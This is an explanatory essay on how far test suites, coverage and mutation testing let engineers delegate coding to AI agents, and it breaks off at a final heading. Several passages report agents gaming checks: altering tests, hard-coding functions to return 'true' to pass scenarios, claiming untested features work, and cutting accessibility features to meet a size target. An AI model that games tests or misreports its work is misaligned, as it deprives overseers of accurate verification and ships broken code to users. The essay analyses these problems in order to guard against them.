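# Test coverage as the limit on delegating software work to AI agents

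## Test suites, coding agents and what delegation means

An automated test is a short program that runs another program and checks the results. Many software projects have hundreds or thousands of these tests, together called a test suite, and programmers run them whenever they change the code to find out whether they have broken something. Many of those changes now come from coding agents, which are AI systems that read a code base, edit it, and run commands and tests in a loop until they judge the task done. Agents produce code faster than people can read it, so engineers have begun to rely on the test suite for some of the checking that people used to do by reading the code. Whether that is wise depends first on what a test can show.

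### One test and its parts

Suppose an online shop charges $5 for delivery and delivers free on orders of $50 or more. One function in the shop's program works out the charge, and one test checks it. In the programming language Python the two might look like this:

```python
def delivery_charge(order_total):
    charge = 5
    if order_total >= 50:
        charge = 0
    return charge

def test_large_order_ships_free():
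    total = 80                        # input
    result = delivery_charge(total)   # call
    assert result == 0                # assertion
```

The input is an order of $80. The call runs the function on that input. The assertion compares the result with the expected value, and the test fails if the two differ. Whoever wrote the test took the 0 in the assertion from the shop's rule, not from the program. Testers call whatever supplies the right answer an oracle, and here the oracle is the rule. *Anatomy of a test*, part of the manual for pytest, a standard Python testing tool, calls these steps "arrange", "act" and "assert", and adds a cleanup step so that one test does not disturb the next.

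This is a unit test, which checks one small piece of code. An integration test checks that a few pieces work together, such as a server and its database. An end-to-end test checks the whole system, for example by placing an order on the shop's website and checking the charge on the receipt. *Testing Overview*, Bender's chapter on testing at Google, gives a very rough target of 80% unit tests, 15% integration tests and 5% end-to-end tests. Unit tests run fast, and a failure in one shows roughly where the fault is. But they can't catch a mismatch between two pieces. If the checkout page sends the order total in cents and the delivery function reads it as dollars, an $8 order is treated as $800 and ships free, even though every unit test passes.

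### Coverage, regressions and merging

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during its tests. Branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of the code's decisions that the tests exercise. In the delivery test, an $80 order runs all four lines of the function's body, so line coverage is 100%. But the test exercises only one of the two outcomes of the `if`, so branch coverage is 50%, and nothing checks what a $20 order costs. Coverage also doesn't measure whether an assertion checks the result of a line, which makes it a weak measure of a test suite.

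Teams keep old tests mainly to catch regressions, meaning things that worked before a change and no longer do. Programmers on a team share one main copy of the code. In many teams, someone who wants to change it opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect. If the team accepts the change, it merges it into the main copy. *Continuous Integration* (Fowler, 2024) describes the practice of the same name, in which everyone merges at least once a day and a server rebuilds the product and runs the tests after each merge. Many teams run the same tests on pull requests too. The result is "green" if every test passes and "red" if any fails. Teams usually respond to red by reverting the latest change.

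Fowler also describes a good suite by imagining an imp that can make simple changes to the product's code, such as disabling a line or reversing a condition, but cannot touch the tests. If the suite is good, any damage the imp does makes at least one test fail. The delivery test doesn't meet this standard, because the imp could delete the line `charge = 5` and the test would still pass, even though every order under $50 would then crash the function.

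### What a coding agent does

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, divides the agent's work into gathering context, acting and verifying. To fix failing tests, the agent might run the suite, read the errors, find, read and edit the relevant files, and run the suite again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the underlying mechanism in OpenAI's agent, Codex. Ordinary software sends the language model the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with either a request to use a tool, such as running a command, or a final message. If the model requests a command, the software runs it, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This can happen hundreds of times for one request. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user without requesting another tool.

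That stopping rule doesn't depend on whether the code works, but a test suite can add that check. During the work, the suite is a guide, because each run produces failures that the model can read and respond to. Without such a check, according to Anthropic's *Best practices*, "looks done" is the only signal and a person has to notice every mistake. At the end of the work, the suite is a gate. Users of Claude Code can attach a script that runs the tests each time the agent tries to finish and sends it back if any fail, though the software lets the agent stop after eight refusals in a row. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends fixed criteria, such as the number of tests passed, so that the agent doesn't have to decide what is good enough. The server that runs the tests before or after a merge is a second gate.

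A slow test suite is a poor guide for an agent even if its results are correct. Agents also sometimes alter tests, which weakens the suite as a gate for accepting their work. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* therefore advises engineers to block edits to test files while an agent is fixing a bug.

With this loop, agents in late 2026 can carry out whole projects. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, describe agents that take a written specification, implement it, write and run tests, repair what fails and declare the result ready for release. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, followed a person with no formal training in software engineering who used agents to build and run a healthcare practice's production platform, including its scheduling and payroll. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) reports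 that an agent reworked 189 files in a 717,000-line code base with no test oracle and no human code review. Willison (2026), in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*, dates the reliability behind such projects to November 2025, when new models from OpenAI and Anthropic took agents from writing code that mostly worked but needed close watching to writing code that almost always did what the user had asked.

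### When delegation is safe

Delegation means accepting an agent's change without a person reading and understanding all of it. Developers differ widely in how far they go. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes one who still reviews every line and describes another, Peter Steinberger, who reads little of the code but watches the agent and steps in when necessary. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) were cautious with production software in large companies, usually delegating small, well-defined tasks that an agent could finish in about a minute. A few let agents run for 15 to 25 minutes, either on prototypes or because they were unusually advanced users. These interviews show how developers work with agents, which may be more or less cautious than the facts warrant.

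Knowing that a team "reviews" its agents' work says little about how the work is checked. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) counts it as review when a developer evaluates the work directly and also when the developer deliberately leaves that to tests or another agent. It is easier to judge how much of a change a person must still read and how much harm a wrong change would do.

Time to read code has become the scarce resource. Ferris and Bonilla cite a practitioner whose weekly output rose from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 after they adopted agents. Under Willison's rule, any approach is acceptable if a bug can harm only the person who asked for the code, but code that other people use needs more care. It also matters whether anyone can undo the damage. A team can revert bad code in minutes, but that does not restore deleted customer records or recover wages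 paid to the wrong person.

Let *q* be the chance that a change is wrong in a way the checks miss, and *C* the cost if it is. As a rough rule, safe delegation means leaving a change unread only when the expected loss, *q* × *C*, is less than the cost of reading it, assuming a careful reader would find the fault. Suppose reading takes $200 of an engineer's time and *q* is one in twenty. If a mistake would cost $500 to fix, the expected loss is $25 and the change can go through unread. If the change affects payroll and a mistake would cost $100,000, the expected loss is $5,000 and someone should read it. Nobody knows *q* precisely, so people estimate it from the tests and their experience with the agent. Better tests and an agent that makes fewer mistakes both lower *q*, but they have little effect on *C*.

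The operator in Ferris and Bonilla's study could not usefully read the code. To limit any damage, she kept production data out of the agents' reach and let nothing into production until she had tried it on a private copy of the system and approved it. To find out what her checks would miss, she had particular failures recreated on purpose and confirmed that the matching test failed. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. The study cannot show that her method led to fewer defects, since it covers a single operator and has no comparison.

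### The oracle problem

Even so, some of her checks used the wrong standard of success. Several monitors passed because steps in the backup process had taken place, but they didn't establish that a usable backup existed.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues of research going back to 1978, defines the problem as telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. A computer can feed a million order totals to the delivery function in moments, but something has to supply the right charge for each one. The survey sorts the possible sources into a few kinds. A formal specification can serve, but most projects don't have one. An earlier version of the program can also serve, although tests based on it will accept its bugs as correct. Some behaviour, such as crashing, is wrong in nearly any program and needs no further oracle, but a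 program that charges the wrong amount does not crash. When none of these sources can supply the answer, a person has to, and people are slow and expensive.

An agent can write tests as easily as code, but Sion and April point out that an agent that misreads a specification will build both on the same misreading. Suppose it takes "$50 or more" to mean "more than $50". It writes `>` in the function and a test that expects a $5 charge on a $50 order, and the suite passes. Existing tests, which somebody else wrote before the agent received the task, avoid this fault because they don't depend on the agent's interpretation. They can still be wrong or out of date.

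SWE-bench, the best-known way of scoring coding agents, is a collection of real software problems. It counts a problem as solved if the agent's change passes tests that people wrote and that the agent has not seen. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* observes that this assumes the tests already encode the correct behaviour. A high score is therefore evidence of how an agent performs when somebody has already written such tests, and weaker evidence of how it would perform on a project where nobody has.

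### What passing tests leave open

Even with a perfect oracle, there are far more inputs than anyone can try. The classic statement of this limit is in *Notes on Structured Programming*, where the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) wrote that testing can be used to show that a program has bugs, "but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion. Each multiplication took tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Testers can only try a sample of the inputs, and that sample may miss whole classes of critical cases.

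The problem grows with the size of the program. Dijkstra reasoned that if each component is correct with probability *p*, a program of *N* components is correct with a probability of about *p*ᴺ. A program of a thousand components, each 99.9% likely to be correct, has about a 37% chance of having no faults.

*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* argues that the slogan slightly overstates the case. If a function has a limited set of inputs, tests can cover all of them, and each test does show whether the function works for the inputs it tries. If the shop accepted only whole-dollar orders up to $1,000, about a thousand tests would cover every case the delivery function could receive. In its advice on bug fixes, Anthropic claims that a test which predates the fix, and which the agent could not rewrite, proves the bug is gone. This is true only for the input in the test.

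Dijkstra's own remedy was to reason about the program's internal structure. A person who delegates gives that up, at least for any part of the change they don't read, and has to rely on tests that check only a sample of the program's behaviour. Fowler accepts Dijkstra's point but still thinks imperfect tests are well worth running. Decades of software practice support this view, but that practice developed among programmers who understood most of the code they merged.

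The amount and quality of a project's existing tests may determine which tasks its owners can hand to an agent. If so, when two tasks in the same code base are equally difficult, the one in the better-tested area should be safer to delegate, and adding good tests to the weaker area should close the gap.

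## Three views of what limits delegation

Engineers who work with coding agents disagree about that prediction. Some accept it and think a project's existing tests determine how much of its work they can hand over. Others regard weak tests as a temporary problem, because an agent can now write the missing ones at little cost. A third group doubts that even good tests help with the hard part of the job, which is knowing what to build and keeping a growing code base understandable. Many of these engineers build or sell tools for agents, and several hold more than one of these views.

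### Tests set the limit

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a general version of this argument in *Verifiability* (2025). He writes that in the 1980s, the best way to predict whether computers would take over a job was to ask whether someone could specify it as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. Today's AI systems learn by practising, so the better predictor now is whether a machine can check the result. Practice needs an environment that is resettable (the system can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts), and rewardable (an automated process can score each attempt). Code suits this kind of practice, and Karpathy thinks that is why AI has advanced faster in coding than in creative or strategic work.

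Strictly, this claim is about how laboratories train models, so it explains why agents are good at code in general but not why an agent does well on one project and badly on another. It bears on individual projects because an agent at work repeats the training process on a small scale. The agent can undo its edits and try again, make many attempts if the test suite runs fast, and score each attempt by running the suite. A suite that takes six hours makes this process inefficient, and without tests the agent can't score its attempts.

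The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that preparation can make work easier to check. Some tasks, such as a sudoku, are already much easier to check than to do. Code often isn't like that, and Wei notes that confirming that someone else's data-processing program works can take as long as writing it. But if somebody has already prepared test cases with "ample coverage", anyone can check a proposed solution quickly. On this account, existing tests are checking work done in advance, which every later change can reuse. Wei also says a check is good when people agree on what counts as a right answer, the check is fast, many copies can run at once, its result closely tracks real quality, and it can rank partial solutions. Test suites usually do well on speed and scale, but how closely a pass tracks real quality is much less certain.

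A check that measures quality poorly can do harm, because the agent will still work to pass it. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had a team of agents write a C compiler, and spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback around them. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, he warns that the verifier has to be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". Suppose the online shop wants to charge $8 for delivery abroad but keep delivery free for large orders, and the only new test checks a $20 order sent to Canada. Code that charges $8 on every foreign order would pass. A faster agent would only make this mistake sooner, though a more perceptive one might have asked about large orders.

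Willison (2025), who has used agents on his own open-source projects, writes in *Vibe engineering* that agents "can fly" with a "robust, comprehensive and stable" test suite. Without one, an agent may report that a feature works when it never tried it, and any change may break something unrelated without anyone noticing.

A test suite that works well for people may still be too weak for agents. AI Engineer's *Making Codebases Agent-Ready*, an account of a 2025 talk by Eno Reyes of the agent company Factory, describes an organisation that gets by with 50% to 60% coverage and a build that fails every third run for no good reason. Its experienced developers know when to run the build again and what to try by hand, but an agent doesn't, because that knowledge isn't in the tests. Reyes concludes that companies' own checks, not the ability of agents, were already the limiting factor. His numbers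 are illustrations rather than measurements, and Factory has a commercial interest in locating the problem in its customers' code, but the mechanism is plausible.

### Agents can supply the missing checks

If tests set the limit, a team can write more of them. Teams mostly haven't because writing tests is tedious and takes a lot of work. The AI researcher Andrew Ng admits that he never took up test-driven development, in which programmers write rigorous tests before the code, because it was too much work. In *Agentic Coding and Agentic Software Testing Go Together*, he argues that this reason has largely gone because agents are good at writing tests. He would focus the extra testing on components deep in a system, where a bug may surface only months later in something built on top. He rarely has agents test web pages extensively, since a broken page is usually easy to see. Reyes makes a similar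 argument and quotes a colleague's slogan, "A slop test is better than no test", provided the test passes when a change is correct and roughly matches what the team intended.

A more careful version of this view separates the effort of implementing a change from the effort of verifying it. In *Agentics*, Clifford, who co-founded a company that sells agent software, observes that agents have greatly reduced the first but reduced the second much less. This tempts people to delegate tasks that are hard both to implement and to verify, and hope the results are right. But tools for checking software are themselves software, so agents can also make verification easier by helping to build them. While building a program that sits between the user and several terminal applications, Clifford wrote down the rules it must never break and set up nightly fuzzing, which runs a program on generated inputs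 to find failures. This took about two extra hours, and he says he could never have justified such thorough testing without agents. He uses the term "verification debt" for the reverse process, in which features shipped without checks make later features harder to check.

StrongDM, a software company, has gone much further and forbids people to write or review code. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, reports that the company built working copies of Slack, Jira, Okta and several Google services for its agents to test against. The company can run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures that would be dangerous to provoke on the real services. Such copies were always possible, but no manager would have paid for them. Amazon's cloud division now offers a similar emulator of its own services, and Willison notes that a large group of agents wrote it.

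McCarthy's team reached this point because ordinary tests had proved inadequate. Its agents took shortcuts, such as making a function return "true" whatever the input, so the team began to keep many of its scenarios outside the code base. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* accepts the economic argument but warns that subtler shortcuts will be harder to catch. The copies also raise their own oracle problem. If the imitation of Slack behaves differently from Slack, code can pass every scenario and still fail on the real service.

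In formal verification, someone writes a precise specification and then proves mathematically that the code always satisfies it. This promises more than any number of tests because a proof covers every input. It used to take too much work for most software. By 2009, proving the 8,700 lines of the seL4 operating-system kernel correct had taken 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line of code. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to reduce this work enough to make verification practical for ordinary software. Mistakes in a model's proofs do no harm, because a small, trusted program checks every proof and rejects the invalid ones, and the agent then tries again. Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty then moves to writing the specification. If the specification misstates the shop's delivery rule, code proved to satisfy it will still charge the wrong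 amount.

In *Closing the verification loop*, Keles, Menon and colleagues describe how engineers at Datadog, which sells tools for monitoring software, tried a mixture of these methods on two large systems. Their agents produced changes too quickly for review to be the main check, so the engineers added a stronger kind of check whenever a fault got past the existing ones. They began by comparing a database server's responses with those of a very simple model, then simulated network and disk failures, and later added formal specifications and limited proofs. One simulation showed that the program was discarding data from memory before it was safely on disk, so a disk failure at the wrong moment would have lost it. Keles, Menon and colleagues write that unit tests don't find such faults, and that a reviewer might find them "on a good day".

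They also claim that agents reverse the old balance of effort between code review and formal methods. Any team could review code, but few had the resources for formal methods. Now an agent can write specifications and simulations as part of its loop. The Datadog team calls the boundary of what machines can check the "verification frontier" and would delegate whatever lies inside it. The team acknowledges that the checks may be wrong, but answers that monitoring the running system will reveal the error. That may be true, but monitoring would reveal some errors only after they had done damage. On both projects, people still defined the rules the system had to obey, strengthened the simulations and approved the architecture.

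Opinions differ on how far the frontier can move. Karpathy (2026) writes in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* that "almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent", and he suggests that a panel of AI judges could assess even prose. But a commentary from the technical publisher O'Reilly on his earlier essay suggests that verification might be harder than training the models.

### Human judgement sets the limit

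Karpathy himself gives one of the best examples for the opposing case. He built a small app where users signed in with Google and bought credits through the payment company Stripe. His agent matched purchases to accounts by email address, so someone who used different addresses for the two might never receive the credits. A test that used the same address for both would pass, and an agent that assumed the addresses always matched would have no reason to test different ones. A person had to see that payments need a permanent user ID. Once someone has seen this, a test for it is easy to write, so the insight was the scarce part. Karpathy approvingly repeats a line he had read online that "you can't outsource your understanding."

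Jenn Cooper, the chief technology officer of the start-up Forestwalk, worries instead about what happens to a code base after hundreds of acceptable changes. Forestwalk's *Test Coverage Won't Save You* responds to the investor Garry Tan, who wants 90% coverage on every pull request and calls tests "the ratchet" that stops a project from slipping backwards. Cooper agrees that tests work like that, but says they preserve whatever the code did before, whether or not it was a good way to do it. Each change passes the tests and looks reasonable by itself, but eventually the project has three nearly identical utilities and several ways of fetching data. Agents imitate the code around them, so the next one may copy any of these or add another. Pike (2026), in *Link*, summarises the conclusion that unit tests at best keep each piece of code coherent, and at worst make it harder to improve the coherence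 of the whole, which is what agents are worst at.

The criticism that tests preserve bad structure applies mainly to tests that depend on the code's internals. A test that only places an order and checks the amount charged will still pass after someone merges the three utilities into one. But it will also pass if no one ever merges them, and this part of Cooper's complaint is harder to answer.

Cooper's remedy is more automated checks. Forestwalk uses "fitness functions", which examine the structure of a system instead of its behaviour. One fails if a change adds more than 5 KiB to the code that users' browsers must download. At first, agents pursued such targets too aggressively. An agent told only to shrink the download may remove features for disabled users, so the failure message now lists what the agent must not sacrifice. Forestwalk also has AI reviewers look for competing patterns,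 and runs a nightly check for tests that protect patterns the team has abandoned. Cooper says these checks miss things and still need human judgement. He therefore partly accepts that agents can help supply what is missing, but maintains that somebody has to decide which patterns are worth keeping.

In older code bases much of what an agent needs to know was never in the code. Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, writes about systems whose behaviour depends on legacy services, institutional memory and the expectations of other teams. The shop's accountants, say, might load its nightly sales file into a spreadsheet that relies on the order of the columns. An agent could tidy the columns, pass every test and break the accounts. Osmani advises teams to write down what an agent can't infer from the code, and to divide the code into zones:

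- In green zones, which have good tests and few connections to other code, agents can work in a tight loop.
- In yellow zones, where quality is mixed, agents may change code only after someone has added characterization tests, which record what the code does now. A zone turns green once it has these tests and its owner has reviewed the agent's first changes.
- In red zones, such as billing, permissions and payroll, a person works alongside the agent at every step, or the work doesn't happen.

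The line between green and yellow depends largely on tests, much as Willison or Reyes would draw it. Whether code is red depends instead on how far the damage would spread and whether anyone could undo it, so a payroll module could have excellent tests and stay red. Osmani also wants a person to decide which code belongs in each zone, since an agent left to choose tends to start in the most sensitive file.

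Delegation can also weaken the understanding that good judgement relies on. In *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, Osmani (2026) recalls merging a feature for marking favourites because the tests passed and it seemed fine in the browser. A few days later he wanted to make a small adjustment and couldn't explain how the feature worked. Armin Ronacher, a programmer quoted by Willison, sees the same loss across whole teams. Changing a colleague's code used to mean reading it and asking questions. Much of that time was wasted, but some of it helped people find out whether they still agreed about the system.

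InfoQ's *AI Coding Assistants Haven’t Sped up Delivery* reports an organisational version of the argument from Leonardo Stern, an engineer at the travel-booking company Agoda. Stern argues that writing code was never the bottleneck, so faster coding has sped up individuals but done little for whole projects. He says it has also put more pressure on specification and verification, which both need human judgement. InfoQ adds figures from the analytics company Faros AI, covering more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks, and their review times rose by 91%. Those teams may have differed in other ways, and reviews would also be slow if the real shortage were of good tests.

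Stern proposes a "grey box" approach, in which an engineer writes a precise specification, judges the result by evidence instead of line by line, and remains fully responsible for what ships. He rejects the "white box" approach of reading every line because it can't keep up with agents, and the "black box" approach of shipping whatever they produce because it is too fragile for a large public service. Much of the evidence in the grey box will come from tests, so the engineer's judgement still depends on how good the tests are.

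### An illustration with two numbers

A simple model shows how far these positions conflict. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that a share *p* of an agent's changes is correct, that correct changes always pass the tests, and that the tests catch a share *d* of the wrong ones. The share of passing changes that is correct is then

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

If *p* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.5, then out of 1,000 changes, 800 are correct and all of them pass. The tests catch 100 of the 200 wrong ones and miss the other 100. The team therefore accepts 900 changes, of which 100 are wrong, or about 111 in every 1,000 accepted. The last column below uses the earlier rule for safe delegation to show the cost of a mistake above which someone should read the change, again assuming that a careful reading costs $200 and finds any fault.

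| Correct changes (*p*) | Wrong changes caught (*d*) | Accepted, of 1,000 | Wrong among those | Wrong per 1,000 accepted | Read if a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 111 | $1,800 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 810 | 10 | 12 | $16,200 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 975 | 25 | 26 | $7,800 |

Better tests cut the rate of accepted errors to a ninth, and a better agent cuts it to less than a quarter with the tests unchanged. An agent that was right 97.6% of the time would do as well with the weak tests as the 80% agent does with the strong ones, so better agents and better tests can partly replace each other. This weakens the claim that existing tests set the limit, since a team that never improves its suite can still delegate more as models improve. But no result in the table would justify accepting a change unread if a mistake in it could cost $100,000.

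The case for human judgement also fits the model. If half of the wrong changes can't be detected by any test, because they duplicate an existing utility or build something nobody wanted, *d* can't rise above 0.5. With *p* at 0.8, at least 111 of every 1,000 accepted changes will then be wrong, however good the test suite becomes.

### The cruxes

The disagreement comes down to five questions of fact:

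- How large is *d* on real projects? Few teams know. If ordinary suites catch nearly every wrong change, most teams could delegate much more than they do. If they catch half, a green result is weak evidence.
- Does *d* hold up when an agent is working to pass the tests? Programmers wrote most suites to catch honest mistakes. An agent sees each failure and tries again, so its remaining errors may collect wherever the tests don't look. If that pressure lowered *d* from 0.95 to 0.5, the share of wrong changes among those accepted would rise ninefold.
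- Can a team raise *d* on demand? Clifford, McCarthy and the Datadog engineers are betting that it can. The bet fails if an agent's tests share the misunderstandings in its code.
- How much of what makes a change good or bad does no test measure? Forestwalk's fitness functions suggest that teams can turn some of it into checks. Unwritten constraints and the question of whether a feature should exist look much harder to convert.
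- Do real outcomes follow the tests? If tests set the limit, the same agent should do better on comparable work in well-tested projects than in poorly tested ones. If the gap closes once agents have written the missing tests, the limit was never fixed. And if results depend more on who specified and reviewed the work, Cooper, Osmani and Stern have the better explanation.

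## How much a passing test suite shows: coverage and mutation testing

Few teams know *d*, the share of wrong changes that their tests catch. Many use coverage as a substitute because standard tools can measure it in one run of the test suite.

### Running a line is not checking it

Suppose a programmer tests the delivery function on an $80 order and a $20 order, but asserts only that it returns a number. Every line runs, and the `if` condition is true for one order and false for the other. Line and branch coverage are therefore both 100%, but the tests would still pass if the function returned a $500 charge for every order.

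Schuler and Zeller proposed checked coverage, which counts a statement only if its result can reach an assertion. According to *Silent Success* (2026), the example that opens their paper has 83% statement coverage and 0% checked coverage. Mature software has the same weakness in places. Commons CLI, a Java library that reads command-line options, has a method that describes an option in text. The library's tests exercise all eight of that method's branch outcomes. But when Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain reversed the outcomes one at a time in *Covered Is Not Checked* (2026), seven of the eight reversals made no test fail, because the tests check only that the text exists and how it begins.

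### Mutation testing, step by step

Mutation testing measures this weakness by damaging the program on purpose, much as Fowler's imp does. A simpler version of the delivery function, with two proper tests, shows how it works:

```python
def fee(total):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5

def test_large_order():
    assert fee(80) == 0

def test_small_order():
    assert fee(20) == 5
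```

These tests also reach 100% line and branch coverage, and this time they check the results.

A mutation tool first runs the suite on the unchanged program, and every test has to pass. It then applies mutation operators, rules for making small edits. Common operators replace a constant, swap one comparison or arithmetic sign for another, change a branch condition, or delete a statement. Each edit produces a mutant, a copy of the program with that one fault. The tool runs the tests on every mutant. The tests kill a mutant if at least one of them fails, and the mutant survives if they all pass. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the total number of mutants.

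Here are four mutants of the condition `total >= 50`:

| Condition in the mutant | $80 order, expects 0 | $20 order, expects 5 | Result | Extra test: $50 order, expects 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `total > 50` | pass | pass | survives | fail |
| `total >= 51` | pass | pass | survives | fail |
| `total < 50` (reversed) | fail | fail | killed | fail |
| always true | pass | fail | killed | pass |

The two tests kill two of the four mutants, a mutation score of 50%. Both surviving mutants charge $5 on an order of exactly $50, an amount neither test checks. Adding `assert fee(50) == 0` as a third test kills them and raises the score to 100%, while coverage stays at 100%.

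Each surviving mutant is a wrong change that the test suite would not have caught. The agent in the earlier example, which took "$50 or more" to mean "more than $50", made the same change as the mutant in the top row. The existing tests at $80 and $20 would still have passed.

A score of 100% depends on which mutants the tool tried. If the tool had also tried `total >= 49`, all three tests would still pass, even though a $49 order would ship free. A test with a $49.99 order, just below the limit, would kill that mutant.

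The score also measures only whether tests detect changes to the current program, so it can be high even when the tests expect wrong answers. Suppose the shop's code had used `> 50` from the start, and someone wrote the third test by copying what the code did, so it expected $5 on a $50 order. That test would kill the mutant `>= 50`, even though that is the shop's real rule.

Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, can't be killed because they behave exactly like the original program. If the shop accepts only whole-dollar orders, `total > 49` and `total >= 50` always give the same fee. No program can identify all equivalent mutants, so a person has to check whether a surviving mutant exposes a gap in the tests. A suite that kills every mutant that can be killed may therefore still score well under 100%.

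### The cost in computing time

In *Efficient mutation analysis by propagating and partitioning infected execution states*, Just, Ernst and Fraser (2014) blame the method's poor scalability on having to run the suite for each of a large number of mutants. JFreeChart, a charting library in the study by Rahman and colleagues, yields 22,390 mutants from its branches alone. If its suite took one minute, running the whole suite on each of them would take more than two weeks. Tools cut this in several ways:

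- They run only the tests that reach the changed line, and can stop at the first failure.
- They spread mutants over many processors, and abandon any run that goes on too long, since a reversed condition can create an endless loop.
- They skip runs that cannot matter. On an $80 order, the original condition and three of the four mutants above are all true, so one run of the original settles the result for those three.
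- They mutate only the code of interest, such as the files in one change.

Google built mutation testing into code review. *State of Mutation Testing at Google* (Petrović and Ivanković, 2018) describes a tool that mutates only changed lines that tests already run. It skips lines such as logging statements, where few people would want another test, and shows surviving mutants to the author and reviewer as comments on the code. About 6,000 engineers were using it at the time. Petrović and colleagues analysed almost 15 million mutants in *Does Mutation Testing Improve Testing Practices?* (2021). Developers who used the tool wrote more tests over time, and their later code left fewer surviving mutants. The researchers also found that the tool would often have flagged a mutant related to a past high-priority bug in the change that introduced the bug.

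Google employees assessed a Google tool, and developers were not randomly assigned to use it, so other habits may explain some of the improvement. The tool also shows only selected mutants, so a review without comments is weaker evidence than a high mutation score. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) briefly describes Google's Productive Coverage system, which similarly refines coverage reports by no longer treating every untested line as equally worth testing. The system brought measurable improvements in test quality.

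### What coverage predicts

*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) is the best-known evidence against relying on coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes drew random suites from the existing tests of five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines. For each program, they made 1,000 suites of each of several fixed sizes, from 3 tests up to 3,000 where the program had enough. They then measured the coverage of all 31,000 suites and the number of mutants each one killed.

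Inozemtseva and Holmes found a strong correlation between coverage and mutants killed when they compared suites of every size together, but usually a low to moderate one among suites of the same size. Larger suites tend to run more code and kill more mutants. Across all sizes, the rank correlation was between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 means that both measures put the suites in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Among suites of the same size, it dropped from at least 0.80 to almost nothing for Joda Time, a date library, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft Office files. Stricter kinds of coverage did no better than simple ones. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding neglected code but makes a bad target.

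The researchers could not inspect every surviving mutant, so they treated any mutant that a program's full test suite failed to kill as equivalent to the original program and excluded it. For Apache POI, this removed 35% of the mutants, some of which probably revealed real gaps in the tests. The study can therefore compare parts of a suite with one another, but it can't show how good the whole suite was.

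Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, object to holding suite size fixed at all. Developers raise coverage mainly by adding tests, so removing the effect of size also removes much of coverage's effect. They point to a study of the existing test suites of 250 Java projects, in which statement coverage correlated strongly with mutants killed and knowing the suite's size did not improve the prediction.

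Both results can be right. Coverage separates projects with many tests from projects with few, but within one project it is a weak guide to which of two suites of similar size is better. Low coverage is therefore a good reason not to delegate, while high coverage is a much weaker reason to delegate.

### Whether mutants resemble real bugs

All of these correlations rest on the assumption that a suite that kills mutants also catches real bugs. Just, Jalali and colleagues checked this in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), using 357 bugs that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. For each bug, they compared the project's tests with and without a test that exposed it. If mutants resemble bugs, adding that test should kill mutants that had survived without it.

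For 73% of the bugs, the new test killed more mutants. Some of these tests did so only because they ran more code. But in 59% of the 258 comparisons where coverage did not rise, the new test still killed at least one extra mutant, though rarely more than three. A real bug may therefore have only one or two mutants that resemble it, and a team that ignores a few surviving mutants in important code may be ignoring those.

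The method fails on the other 95 bugs, though better operators could have imitated 32 of them. The remaining 63, about one bug in six, resembled no mutant that a tool could reasonably make. In 37 of those, the algorithm itself was wrong. In one of the others, the code checked whether either of two numbers was zero by multiplying them, which fails when the product is too large for the computer to store. An agent that misunderstands a task is likely to write the wrong algorithm, and a high mutation score offers little protection against that.

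The 73% may also be too high. Just and colleagues began with 1,179 candidate fixes and kept only bugs that a test could reproduce, and all five programs were well tested. A later study used 231 of the same bugs with random test suites of fixed size and found only a weak link between mutants killed and bugs caught. Chen and colleagues reject that result for the same reason as before. In their own comparison, suites built to kill every mutant caught more real bugs than suites built for full coverage, but were also much larger. A team that keeps adding tests until few mutants survive should get a better suite, but will have more tests to maintain.

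The newest evidence on AI-written tests comes from *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026), in which 11 language models wrote about 101,000 tests for 318 Java methods that had once contained bugs. When the models worked from the corrected code, the models whose tests had higher branch coverage or mutation scores caught more of the real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 for each measure. The link was weak among suites from a single model. When the models worked from the buggy code, coverage no longer predicted whether their tests would expose the bug. Mutation testing could not help either, because it requires tests that pass, and a test that exposes the bug fails.

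Both measures are therefore better suited to refactoring or migration, where the aim is to preserve the program's behavior, than to code that may already be wrong.

### How well tested current projects are

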